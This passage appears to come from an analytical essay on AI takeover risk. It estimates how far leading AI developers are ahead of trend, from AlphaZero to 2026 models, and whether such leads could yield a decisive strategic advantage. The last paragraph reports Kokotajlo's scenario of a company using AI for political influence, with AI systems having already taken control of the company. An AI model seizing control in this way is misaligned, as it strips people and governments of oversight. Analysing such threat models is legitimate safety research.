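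The gaps can still be compared with an older one in AI. Christiano and colleagues, in the discussion with Cotra, tried to estimate how far ahead of schedule AlphaZero was. This successor to AlphaGo learned Go by playing against itself. Programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on Elo, a rating system for players, and AlphaZero was 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years' progress in about five. Christiano's best guess, after allowing for extra hardware and other distortions, was that it was about ten years ahead. Yudkowsky doubted their measure of progress but still thought the jump was large.

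The lead over the trend was about ten years in a field with little investment, and about seven months in one skill in 2026, when companies were spending far more. This fits Christiano's view that leads shrink as a field becomes an industry. It fits less well with his view that the remaining leads are small, because progress is now so fast that a few months can make a large difference.

Based on Mozilla's figures, the gap may shrink further. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's figures are less encouraging for open models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, but several gaps in between were larger.

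### How far this is from a decisive advantage

A chipmaker with a 31-month lead could not dominate its suppliers or its government. Kokotajlo's original argument gives a way to estimate when a lead in AI would be enough for dominance. If dominance takes a lead equivalent to 30 years during the Industrial Revolution, a seven-month lead is enough only if technology as a whole is advancing about 50 times as fast as it did then, and a three-month lead only if it is advancing about 120 times as fast. Both figures depend on his rough historical judgement that 30 years would be enough, and on the leader being ahead in most of the technologies that matter in a conflict.

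None of the gaps measured in 2026 is that broad. Mythos Preview's lead was in exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic responded by giving other companies access so they could repair their software. Hacking could do great damage quickly, so a narrow lead may be dangerous even if it isn't decisive. A narrow lead in chipmaking did no comparable harm, because denser transistors are not in themselves a means of attack.

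It also matters whether the leader is a country or a company. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead technologically and then easily win a war, and that this could happen faster as progress speeds up. He thought this was much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government, because it might use its AI in lobbying and political campaigns to gain control of the government. He usually imagined that AI systems would already have taken control of the company.
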